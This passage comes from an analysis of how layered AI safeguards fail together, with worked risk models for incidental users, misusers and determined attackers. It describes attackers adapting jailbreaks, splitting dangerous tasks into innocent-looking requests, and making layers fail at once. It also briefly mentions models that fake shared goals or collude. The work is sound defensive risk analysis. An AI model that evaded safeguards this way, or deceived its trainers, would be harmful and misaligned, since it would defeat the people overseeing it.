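A developer could try capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The developer would use two classifiers in place of the two catches.

Suppose reviewers confirm that both classifiers caught 600 harmful requests, that only classifier A caught another 200, and that only classifier B caught another 100. B caught 600 of A's 800, or 75%. If B also caught 75% of the requests that A missed, its 100 extra catches came from a total of about 133, so about 33 requests got past both. In general:

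estimated joint misses = (caught only by A × caught only by B) / caught by both

The weak point is the assumption that B does equally well on the requests A caught and the requests A missed, which amounts to assuming independence. If some requests are hard for both classifiers, B will do worse on those that A missed. The two classifiers would have caught the same 900 requests if there had been 150 joint misses instead of 33, but φ would be 0.32 and the joint miss rate would be 14.3% instead of 3.6%. A developer therefore can't use capture-recapture to check whether two layers fail independently, because the method assumes that they do.

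The estimate can still be useful as a minimum if the layers' misses overlap more than expected by chance, as they usually do for two language models, because the true number of joint misses is then higher. With a third classifier, the analyst can drop the assumption that each pair is independent, but must then assume that the pairwise overlaps explain the triple overlap. This second assumption is also doubtful, since the 15 leading models mentioned earlier were all wrong together far more often than expected from their pairwise correlations.

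Replacing one classifier with a source that works differently, such as the customer reports that Sangfor receives, would help more. Customers can recognise harm that two similar classifiers both miss. But they can report only what they notice, and they would probably also miss a polite question about a phone's location setting.

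## Adding up risk across the three populations

A safety case needs one figure for the whole service, but a developer who samples incidental users' requests and runs red-team tests for determined attackers ends up with several joint miss rates. To combine them, the developer has to weight each population's rate by the number of harmful requests that population sends and the harm a miss causes.

For population i, let nᵢ be the number of harmful requests a year, qᵢ the joint miss rate and hᵢ the average harm from one joint miss. Then:

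expected harm = Σ nᵢ × qᵢ × hᵢ

Statisticians call this a stratified mixture model. The traffic is a mixture of groups, and the analyst works out each group's risk separately before adding the results. If nobody has measured qᵢ directly, the analyst can calculate it from that population's individual miss rates and dependence assumption.

Adding up the average harm from each population requires no assumption about dependence between them. If casual misusers copy an attack from a fraud gang, both groups will get through in the same weeks, which makes the total harm vary more from month to month, but its average is still the sum of the three averages.

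### A million harmful requests

Suppose a service with two safeguard layers receives a million harmful requests a year. The numbers here are invented, and one unit of harm is the average harm done when an incidental user gets a harmful answer.

| | Incidental users | Casual misusers | Determined attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| First layer misses | 5% | 10% | 60% |
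| Second layer misses | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Dependence assumption | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.4 | Worst case |
| Harm per joint miss | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |

For incidental users, the joint miss rate would be 0.5% if the layers failed independently. The overlap adds 0.3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90), or 1.96%, so the joint miss rate is 2.46% and about 22,200 requests get through. For casual misusers, the same calculation gives 2% + 4.8% = 6.8%, or about 6,700 requests. For determined attackers, the joint miss rate equals the better layer's miss rate of 50%, so 500 requests get through.

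The next table compares these separate assumptions with a single assumption for everyone.

| Assumption | Joint misses | Harm: incidental | Harm: casual | Harm: determined | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence for all | 6,780 | 4,500 | 9,900 | 300,000 | 314,400 |
| Separate assumptions | 29,400 | 22,200 | 33,700 | 500,000 | 556,000 |
| Worst case for all | 55,400 | 45,000 | 49,500 | 500,000 | 594,500 |

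Assuming the worst case for everyone nearly doubles the estimated number of joint misses compared with separate assumptions, but it raises the estimated harm by only 7%, because determined attackers cause 90% of the harm and get the worst-case assumption either way. Assuming independence for everyone lowers the estimated harm by 43%, mostly because it cuts the attackers' estimated joint miss rate from 50% to 30%.

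### Counting people, requests or harm

Suppose each incidental user sends one harmful request a year, each casual misuser sends ten and each determined attacker sends 100. The weight of each group then depends heavily on whether the analyst counts users or requests.

| Share of | Incidental users | Casual misusers | Determined attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.001% |
| Harmful requests | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
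| Joint misses | 75% | 23% | 1.7% |
| Harm | 4% | 6% | 90% |

Request logs already include retries, but surveys count people. An analyst who treated casual misusers' share of people in a survey as their share of requests would give them about a ninth of their proper weight.

Harm also may not grow with every miss. A fraud gang can use each new email on new victims, but someone who needs one set of instructions does the same harm with one answer as with fifty. In the example, each of the ten attackers gets about 30 answers under independence and 50 under worst-case dependence. If one answer is enough, nearly every attacker succeeds either way, so the dependence assumption hardly matters for this group. If the plan needs 40 different answers, a typical attacker fails under independence but succeeds under worst-case dependence. A developer therefore has to know what the attackers want before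 choosing a value for harm per miss.

### Mixing the groups creates dependence

Pooling all the requests to measure one φ for everyone creates a correlation of its own, as in the earlier example of 900 requests from two groups.

Suppose the two layers miss independently within every population. Then 6,780 of the million requests, or 0.68%, get past both. Across all requests, the first layer misses 5.55% and the second 11.03%, and the product of those rates is only 0.61%. The difference is the covariance between the groups' miss rates:

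pooled joint miss rate = p̄₁p̄₂ + Σ wᵢ(p₁ᵢ − p̄₁)(p₂ᵢ − p̄₂)

Here wᵢ is population i's share of requests, p₁ᵢ and p₂ᵢ are the two layers' miss rates on that population, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the pooled rates. Both layers do worse than average on casual misusers and determined attackers, so the sum is positive. Determined attackers send 0.1% of the requests but account for about a third of the sum.

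The effect is small in this example, where it produces a pooled φ of about 0.01. With the separate assumptions, the pooled φ is 0.32, and nearly all of it comes from overlap within the groups. That value is close to the incidental users' 0.3 but far from the determined attackers' 0.82 or so. An analyst who applied 0.32 to the attackers' own miss rates would expect 379 of their requests to get through instead of 500.

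Pooling distorts the harm estimate much more than the count, because the requests most likely to get through are also the most harmful, and multiplying separate averages ignores that connection. If every request got through, the average harm per request would be 2.395 units. Multiplying a million requests by the correct pooled joint miss rate of 2.94% and by 2.395 gives about 70,400 units, an eighth of the 556,000. Even a pooled worst case, with a joint miss rate of 5.55%, gives only about 133,000. A worst-case assumption gives an upper bound on total harm only if the analyst applies it within each population and then adds up the results.

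Counterterrorism analysts have had the same problem. The US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence" to decide which infrastructure to protect first. In the chatbot example, the factors would be the number of harmful requests, the joint miss rate and the harm per miss. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) objects, among other things, that the product ignores correlations among its factors. Splitting the traffic by population removes the part of the correlation that comes from differences between groups. Some correlation may remain within a group, for instance if the most skilled attackers also have the most dangerous plans.

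### Weights known only as ranges

No developer knows exactly how many harmful requests come from determined attackers each year. Suppose the evidence supports anything from 100 to 10,000 instead of exactly 1,000, with the other two groups unchanged.

| Requests from determined attackers | Harm, separate assumptions | Harm, worst case for all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105,800 | 144,500 | 37% |
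| 1,000 | 555,800 | 594,500 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 5,055,800 | 5,094,500 | 0.8% |

The two policies always differ by about 38,700 units, all from incidental users and casual misusers. The 7% therefore depends entirely on the invented number of attackers and the harm they do. Uncertainty about that number changes the total almost fiftyfold, far more than the choice of policy does.

Sorting errors matter for the same reason. One request from a determined attacker has an expected harm of 500 units, about 20,000 times that of a request from an incidental user. If 900 of the 900,000 "incidental" requests came from determined attackers, the total expected harm would rise from 556,000 to about a million.

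When the analyst uses ranges for each population's share instead of its number of users, the shares can't all be at their highest values at once, because they have to add up to 100%. To find the highest possible harm, the analyst gives determined attackers the largest share the evidence allows, then does the same for casual misusers, and leaves the rest to incidental users.

The uncertain inputs may also depend on each other. In a year with many attackers, most might be small-time fraudsters, so the average harm could fall as the number of attackers rises. If nobody knows whether it does, the analyst can use a method such as Iskandar's to cover every dependence the evidence allows.

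### Weights that respond to the safeguards

The number of determined attackers depends partly on how well the safeguards work, so a range isn't enough to represent it, as it would be for a fixed but unknown number. If the developer improves a layer and cuts the layers' joint miss rate on attackers from 50% to 25%, the benefit depends on what the attackers do next.

| Attackers' response | Requests | Joint misses | Harm |
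|---|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 1,000 | 250 | 250,000 |
| Half of them give up | 500 | 125 | 125,000 |
| They send twice as many requests | 2,000 | 500 | 500,000 |
| They find a new technique that works half the time | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 |

They might also move to another company's model. The expected harm from this group through the developer's service would then fall to zero, although the public might be no safer. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a company's safety measures are less effective if its competitors lack comparable protections. A safety case should therefore state whether it counts harm done through the developer's service or harm to the public as a whole.

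When attackers share a working technique, miss rates rise for the other groups. If casual misusers sent 10,000 requests using a copied attack that works half the time, 5,000 would get through instead of 680. The harm from this group would rise by 21,600 units, which is modest here only because each missed request does little harm. The AI Security Institute also expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to grow after a model's release.

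Cox's more fundamental objection to the formula is that estimates of each attack's likelihood can mislead if they ignore how intelligent opponents use information and experience to pursue their goals. In an example from Brown and Cox, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker picks the third, so whatever ranking the experts produce will be wrong.

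Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from either attack to 200,000. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Splitting the budget then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B, which seems the obvious choice because B is more likely to succeed.

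Cox recommends two-level models instead. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best after that response. Suppose one type of attack on a chatbot succeeds 40% of the time and another 30%, and the developer can cut the two rates by a total of 20 percentage points. All attackers currently use the first type. A developer using fixed weights would cut that type's success rate to 20% and expect harm to halve. The attackers would then switch to the second type, and harm would fall by only a quarter. Cutting both rates to 25% would reduce harm by three eighths, because attackers would gain nothing by switching.

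A two-level model can fail too, because it needs a good guess at what attackers want and how much they know. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) still concluded that treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence was "philosophically suitable". This is compatible with Cox's criticism, since a function, unlike a product of three fixed numbers, can allow the three quantities to affect each other.

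Fixed weights are still reasonable for incidental users. The person with the bathroom cleaner doesn't ask more often because a classifier has become weaker.

### The uplift model

Published models of AI misuse deal with these problems in different ways. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds to what would happen without it. Its basic formula is:

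risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of serious attempts at large-scale harm each year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant and for a world with the assistant and its safeguards, and the difference is the uplift.

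Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Suppose someone needs r answers and would get Q of them a day from an assistant without safeguards. Getting those answers would take r/Q days, and evading the safeguards takes a further E(r) days. The person has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

For example, suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and those who get all the answers they need have a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 30 days, and 40 of the 100 are willing to work that long. If evading the safeguards takes another 20 days, only ten are willing to work the full 50 days, so expected successes fall from four a year to one. If half a success a year would have happened without any assistant, the uplift with safeguards is 0.5 successes a year.

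The model therefore allows for people who give up. It doesn't allow for newcomers or shared techniques, because it assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, each independent of the others. It also covers only novice senders. A developer could run it separately for other groups, but it wouldn't suit the person with the bathroom cleaner, who spends no time trying to evade anything.

Dependence still matters when the developer adds the time lost to account bans, which Clymer and colleagues measure in a separate test. The developer can add the average time lost to bans to the average time spent evading classifiers whether or not the two are related. But the number of people who finish within 50 days depends on whether those who are quick at evading classifiers are also quick at getting new accounts.

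In the simulation of a published universal jailbreak, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because each attempt needs a long time to succeed. For the developer who expects 50,000 harmful requests a year, it took less than a week in the earlier example, where every harmful answer counted at once. The populations therefore also differ in how quickly an answer leads to harm.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

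In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) split risk into scenarios by who attacks, what they attack and how. They note that simple ways of combining the arguments in a safety case often rely on "problematic assumptions of independence".

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a companion report from December 2025 by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur email phishing to state espionage. For each, the researchers calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The best AI systems of the time increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with a world without useful AI. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from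 AI.

The weights were the hardest to estimate. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, and their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Language models role-playing experts supplied estimates for the other eight scenarios. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the models' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

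The report does include some dependence. The experts estimated each step of an attack assuming the previous step had succeeded. Each run of the simulation uses a single expert's estimates, so it can reflect that expert's pessimism about several factors at once. But where an attacker can use either of two techniques, the model treats the success of each as independent of the other.

The researchers assume in their models that every attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so none of this concerns dependence between safeguards. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, a factor they left out because even the leading AI models were still prone to jailbreaks. If an analyst estimated this probability separately for each scenario, it would have much the same function as qᵢ in the sum above.

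### Safeguards that work differently for each tier

Anterola and colleagues come closer to the three-population model. They divide cyberattackers into five tiers and estimate how much harm each tier would add per year with help from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They then estimate how much of that harm would remain under different forms of access.

| Attackers | Added harm with public access | Remaining with safety filters | Remaining with access only for vetted customers |
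|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (low skill, high volume) | $26.4 billion | 60% | 0.1% |
| Tier 2 | $23.3 billion | 58% | 0.5% |
| Tier 3 | $18.0 billion | 55% | 0.9% |
| Tier 4 | $0.24 billion | 50% | 4.5% |
| Tier 5 (nation states) | $0.01 billion | 45% | 9% |

In this model, the two lowest tiers cause 73% of the added harm, whereas in the invented example a few determined attackers cause 90%. This is because the model starts with 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords, each causing a $10,000 loss if it succeeds, and only 12 attempts at a national-scale attack, each causing a $10 billion loss if it succeeds. Both types succeed 10% of the time, so the password thefts cost $80 billion and the national-scale attacks $12 billion. A developer therefore can't assume that the rarest and most skilled attackers always cause most of the harm.

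The 73% also comes from assumptions rather than measurements. Anterola and colleagues chose the starting figures to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion in global cybercrime damage, and they call the dominance of the lower tiers a modelling choice. The percentages for safeguards aren't based on measurements either. The column for safety filters looks doubtful because it has filters working best against nation states, whereas attackers who adapted to the safeguards in the tests described earlier usually got through more often. The last column is easier to believe, since a state can set up a front company to pass a customer check and an amateur usually can't.

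The percentages differ by tier, but the same formula produces all five. It multiplies an attacker's access, the share of the AI's ability that remains, the volume of use and the chance of escaping detection, then adds an allowance for leaks. Multiplying averages ignores any link between the factors. If the people who get past a customer check are also the best at avoiding detection, the product is too low, and this could easily be a bigger problem for states than for amateurs.

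The cyber part of the paper also leaves out correlation between the steps of an attack. Multiplying the estimated probabilities of each step in taking over a company's network gives an 8.4% chance of success, while Claude Mythos Preview completed a full simulated attack in six of ten trials. Correlation might explain part of this sevenfold gap, but the step estimates came from a different kind of attack, so they may be wrong for this one.

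The part on biological weapons handles correlation better. It conditions each step on the attackers' tier and on success in the earlier steps, because a team that can do one difficult laboratory task can probably do the next. This is the closest any of these models comes to a separate dependence assumption for each population. But it applies only to the steps of an attack, and Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to quantify the total risk.

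No published misuse model seems to vary the dependence between safeguards by population. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events altogether.

The tools for including it already exist. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. Its survey of company policies shows that Amazon and Microsoft already define some danger thresholds by the attacker's skill. For a safeguard stack, the network could start with the sender's population and link it to each layer's misses and to the harm. Another link between the layers would represent the overlap that remains within each population. With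 two layers and three populations, the part of the network that covers misses would need two individual miss rates and a φ for each population, or nine numbers in total.

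## Whether one worst-case assumption should cover everyone

Measuring how often layers fail together in each population takes a lot of work. A developer could avoid most of it by assuming worst-case dependence for everyone, since that requires only the individual layers' miss rates. This will overestimate how often all the layers fail together for some populations, but that doesn't always lead to a worse decision.

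### How far the worst case overshoots

If two layers miss independently, the true joint miss rate is the product of their miss rates, while the worst case is the smaller of the two. Dividing the worst case by the true rate gives:

overstatement = 1 / (the larger miss rate)

Suppose an input classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and an output classifier independently misses 40%. Together they miss 4%, but the worst-case assumption gives 10%, which is 2.5 times the true rate. Adding a third independent layer that misses 25% cuts the true rate to 1% but leaves the worst case at 10%, which is now 10 times the true rate. For any number of independent layers, the worst case overstates the true rate by a factor of 1 divided by the product of all the miss rates except the lowest.

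Overlap shrinks the overstatement quickly. For two layers with the same miss rate p, it is:

overstatement = 1 / (p + φ(1 − p))

| Each layer misses | φ = 0 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

If φ is positive, the worst-case estimate is less than 1/φ times the true value, however good the layers become. With a φ of 0.3, it is at most about 3.3 times the true value.

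On Yang's test actions, assuming the worst case would have overstated the combined miss rate about eightfold for text rules paired with an AI judge, but only twofold for two judges that each missed 10.5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed's six-layer stack let through 57% of adapted attacks, and its best layer alone let through 65%, so the worst case was only slightly too high there. The overstatement is largest when different kinds of layers face people who don't adapt.

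### When the difference changes a decision

Using one worst-case assumption instead of separate assumptions changes a release decision only if the tolerated risk lies between the two resulting risk estimates. One example is the developer who expects 50,000 harmful requests a year, all from incidental users, and can tolerate 1,000 harmful answers. The estimates below use the joint miss rates that Yang's own test actions suggested for layers that each miss 10%.

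| Stack | Harmful answers, measured dependence | Harmful answers, worst case | Does the choice matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules and a language model | 400 to 750 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Two language models | 2,000 to 3,200 | 5,000 | No, both estimates are too high |
| Any stack whose best layer misses 1% | At most 500 | 500 | No, both estimates are low enough |

In the earlier example of a million harmful requests, the two policies gave totals only 7% apart, so the choice between them would matter only if the limit fell between those totals.

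For this test, the developer can calculate the worst case first. If it is below the limit, the developer doesn't need to measure dependence. If the figure is above the limit even assuming independence, measuring how much the layers' misses overlap is unlikely to help, and the layers themselves have to improve. The developer needs that measurement only when the limit falls between the two figures.

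Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for controlling high-risk AI systems, gives a variant of the beta-factor model that suits this middle case. Suppose a common weakness defeats every layer on at most a share γ of harmful requests, and the layers miss independently on the rest. Then:

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

With two layers that each miss 10% of the remaining requests and a γ of 1%, the limit is 1.99%, which just meets the developer's 2% requirement. If γ is 1.5%, two layers are no longer enough, but a third layer with the same miss rate lowers the limit to 1.6%. If γ is above 2%, no number of extra layers can make the safety case succeed under this model. The developer would then need to find evidence that the common weakness affects less than about 1% of harmful requests, or remove the weakness.

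### The case for a single default

Nobody can see which population a request comes from, and Eslamimehr warns that "content risk is not person-level intent". Applying a single default to everyone avoids only part of this problem, because the individual miss rates also differ between populations. In the earlier example, a worst case based on pooled rates came to less than a quarter of the harm that separate estimates gave. Under either policy, an analyst therefore needs a rough estimate of the share of requests that come from attackers. Estimating that share doesn't require identifying anyone, and the analyst can use the highest share consistent with the evidence.

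Attackers can also pass as incidental users. If a service relaxed its safeguards for accounts that looked innocent, the fraud gang would make its accounts look innocent. A developer can avoid this by using separate dependence assumptions only in the safety case, while the live safeguards treat every request alike. The gang then gains nothing if an analyst misclassifies its requests. The estimate is still less accurate, because any count based on the developer's logs misses the best-disguised attackers. The developer should therefore not assume that it has caught every attacker.

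A third concern is that developers have a motive to assume favourable dependence. A company that wants to release a model would prefer a φ of 0.05 to one of 0.3, and it can try different test sets, labels and ways of counting until it gets the lower figure. Nuclear regulators faced a similar concern. In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy of using probabilities more widely, partly to remove unnecessary conservatism from its rules. One commenter had objected that the draft seemed biased towards deregulation. The NRC replied that probabilities should also support additional requirements where appropriate, and that it did not intend them to replace defence in depth.

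A similar safeguard for AI would be to start from the worst case and let a developer depart from it only with measurements for the population in question, as Srivastava's method does for safeguards in general. The developer could also publish both estimates to show how much of the result depends on the assumption. The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), has a comparable rule that organisations should assess how their assumptions about attackers' numbers, abilities and motives affect the claim that a risk is tolerable. A fixed dependence assumption wouldn't remove the developer's motive anyway, since the developer could still choose easy tests for the individual miss rates.

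The remaining argument is that an intelligent adversary can make failures coincide. Thomas (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, points out that safety analysts may treat unpredictable, unlikely events as independent, but not when a cyberattack is possible, because an attacker might produce "any desired pattern of unlikely events". In a mailing-list discussion, *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* (2016), the engineer Kevin Driscoll argued that a system designed for extremely low failure rates already has to survive nearly everything an attacker could do, because the same events will eventually occur naturally. His one exception was a coordinated attack on independent components, which is the kind of attack a safeguard stack has to withstand.

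This is a good reason to assume the worst case for determined attackers and for casual misusers who copy their attacks. It has little bearing on the person with the bathroom cleaner, who isn't coordinating anything.

### The case against it

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states, "Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The worst-case dependence assumption gives credit only to the best layer, so it can lead a developer to add the wrong layer.

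Yang compared possible additions to stacks of three AI judges, counting referrals to a person as misses. On its own, the rule layer missed 13.9% of dangerous actions and the average judge missed 13.3%, so individual miss rates alone would slightly favor adding another judge. But across the four possible three-judge stacks, the rule layer caught a total of 86 actions that the judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22 and the blocklist of 50 patterns caught nine.

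Some people would accept this drawback when the threat is a capable attacker. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that such an attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one very secure layer can be the better choice. For example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will stop a government that knows about unpublished software flaws. But OscarD also gives reasons to keep several layers. Even a weak layer may delay an attacker or raise an alarm, and a second layer is a hedge against a mistake in the safety case for the first.

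A developer can also give diverse layers some credit by applying the worst-case assumption separately to each type of attack, as in the earlier example based on Littlewood and Strigini's work. This credit is no longer justified once attackers find a type that every layer misses.

A single default can also lead to more false refusals. If only the best layer counts, the developer's easiest way to satisfy the safety case is to lower that layer's threshold until it meets the limit alone. To see how large this effect could be, suppose a classifier's scores for harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve, with averages four standard deviations apart, and the developer wants a joint miss rate of 2%.

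| Assumption | Miss rate allowed per layer | Highest total false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, independence | 14.1% | 0.34% |
| Two layers, φ = 0.3 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| Worst case, one layer does all the work | 2% | 2.6% |

For a million harmless requests, assuming the worst case leads to about 26,000 false refusals, compared with at most 15,000 if the developer can show that φ is 0.3. The totals for two layers assume that the layers never refuse the same harmless request, so the real difference would probably be larger.

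Eslamimehr's design accepts such drawbacks because it puts limiting catastrophic risk first. The system chooses only among responses that keep this risk below a fixed ceiling, and it weighs refusals of harmless requests, delay and loss of privacy only when making that choice. If no response meets the ceiling, it picks the least dangerous legal one. That ranking is reasonable for help with a biological weapon. It seems hard to justify for forged doctor's notes, because preventing one more forgery would always matter more than refusing any number of nurses and novelists with harmless requests.

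Finally, a worst-case estimate can look safe while relying on miss rates that are too low. For example, the guard model's measured miss rate rose from 3% to 19% with a different attacker. Separate assumptions need accurate miss rates too, but a developer who has "assumed the worst" may feel less need to look for a better attacker. A safety case should therefore list the attackers its miss rates cover.

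### Sorting by harm instead of by sender

A compromise is to divide requests by the harm they could cause. The developer would assume worst-case dependence for requests that could lead to catastrophe, such as those for help with biological weapons, and use measured dependence for milder ones. A classifier can often recognise the topic of a request but rarely the sender's intentions. Mild requests are also common enough for the developer to measure how often the layers miss them together, while successful requests for catastrophic help should be too rare to measure.

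Engineers who protect power grids and similar systems already start from the possible harm. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* assumes that a skilled and determined adversary will get into any network they target. The owner then decides which functions need full protection. That assumption is more pessimistic than worst-case dependence, which still credits the best layer with everything it stops.

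In the example of a million harmful requests, sorting by harm would give the same answer as sorting by population, because the most harmful requests all came from determined attackers, but the answers differ for the fraud gang. Each fake bank email does limited harm, so the developer would use the dependence it measured on ordinary traffic. Suppose 1.5% of ordinary fraud requests get past both layers, but 25% of the gang's adapted ones do. If the gang sends 10,000, the developer will expect 150 successes and get 2,500. The developer therefore still needs separate miss rates for attackers, even for mild harms, which brings back part of the division by population.

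Someone could also split a dangerous task into requests that each look innocent. In the tests of Claude Fable 5.1 described earlier, this worked in four of ten sessions with help from a weaker model. No single request belongs in the catastrophic category, so the strict assumption never applies. Applying it to every request wouldn't help much either. If the policy allows each piece, the best layer lets nearly all of them through, and the worst-case limit of 2% doesn't cover them because it was measured on openly dangerous requests.

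The developer could move every request that might contribute to a catastrophe into the strict category, but that would include a lot of ordinary chemistry and programming. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when a service can't link requests to one person, stronger protection brings more false blocks. They suggest better identity links or a cost for opening new accounts.

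Monitoring several accounts together can recover some of the missing information. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) caught misuse spread over several accounts 30% earlier in the attack than standard monitors. In a two-month red-team exercise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks because attackers reused variants of them across accounts. For split tasks, a safety case should count completed tasks instead of requests and separately estimate how often this kind of monitoring fails.

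### How railways and nuclear plants handle attackers

Safety engineers in other industries have had to decide how to treat independence claims when someone might attack the system. Some now write security-informed safety cases, which consider deliberate attacks as well as the accidents that were originally the argument's only concern.

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) shows how this works for a device such as a hospital infusion pump. It goes through each claim in the existing safety case and examines how an attack could affect it. The hazards stay the same, since too much medicine is dangerous whatever the cause, but their likelihood may change. The revised case has to describe the attackers and their resources, and consider how protection may weaken as attackers improve. Defence in depth needs particular attention, since an attacker may be able to defeat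 barriers that the safety analysis treated as independent.

The rail code gives similar advice, but it is only partly separate support because Robin Bloomfield and Robert Stroud also helped write it. It warns that the independence of backup components and layered barriers is "no longer guaranteed" if all of them are open to attack. Because attack frequencies are so uncertain, it suggests designing a system to withstand attackers up to a stated level of ability. It borrows a seven-level scale of ability, from people who run tools they don't understand to states that can tamper with a product before it reaches the customer.

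A developer could use the same method for a chatbot. Wherever the safety case multiplies two miss rates, the analyst would ask whether one person could defeat both layers with the same request, and how much skill that would take. The multiplication might then be valid for incidental users but not for anyone above a certain skill level.

US nuclear regulation makes a similar division. For accidents, the NRC encourages the use of probabilities alongside its traditional rules. For attacks, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes an adversary whom plant operators must be able to defend against "with high assurance". *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024), from Sandia National Laboratories, says scenario-based risk analysis has made nuclear plants safer and cheaper to run, but cautions that safety methods "do not automatically do a good job in security".

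None of this means using one worst-case assumption for every threat. Nuclear plant operators analyse the same barriers in one way for broken pumps and in another for saboteurs. The comparison is limited because few people attack nuclear plants and operators can inspect anyone at the gate. A chatbot receives requests from millions of strangers, who usually lose nothing if an attack fails.

### Seven alignment techniques with shared failures

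The same question arises when developers combine several training methods to make the model itself behave safely. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined which of seven conditions might make each of seven AI safety techniques fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. One uses people's ratings of a model's answers, another uses ratings from an AI system that follows written principles, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

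- AI abilities grow very quickly or reach an extreme level.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares human goals.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, spoils the model's behaviour elsewhere.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

Adding the other two techniques to human ratings would therefore cover none of these conditions. A more promising pair is AI debate, in which two systems argue before a judge, and representation engineering, which changes the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that only dangerous generalisation threatens both.

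The techniques that share the fewest failures with current training also tend to be the most expensive or reduce performance the most, a drawback Dung and Mai call a "safety tax". Competing companies therefore have a reason to avoid these techniques. A developer building a stack of safeguards faces a milder version of this choice, since adding another copy of a familiar language model is easier than developing a different kind of safeguard.

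These are judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai describe them as exploratory. They describe iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems, as prone to deception and collusion in their text but as prone to neither in their summary table. Two techniques that share a failure condition may also still fail at different times, so nobody can derive a value of φ from the table. In practice, several training methods behind one model's refusals still make up one layer of a safeguard stack.

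The online magazine Foom covered the analysis in October 2025, and a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that it applies a safety mindset where a security mindset is needed. The reader argued that correlation between failures doesn't matter if an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The article's author accepted the criticism.

The objection is partly unfair to Dung and Mai, who already treat the AI as something like an adversary in two of their seven conditions, deception and collusion between AI systems. But their table covers the conditions one at a time, and an adversary could try to bring about several together.

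Correlation between layers still matters. Suppose each of two layers misses 1% of the possible wordings of a request. If they miss the same wordings, someone trying wordings at random needs about 100 attempts on average to get past both. If the misses are independent, the average is 10,000. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt, and can fix one problem without disturbing the other, might solve the two problems separately in about 200 attempts. In that case, independent misses double the number of attempts instead of multiplying it by 100.
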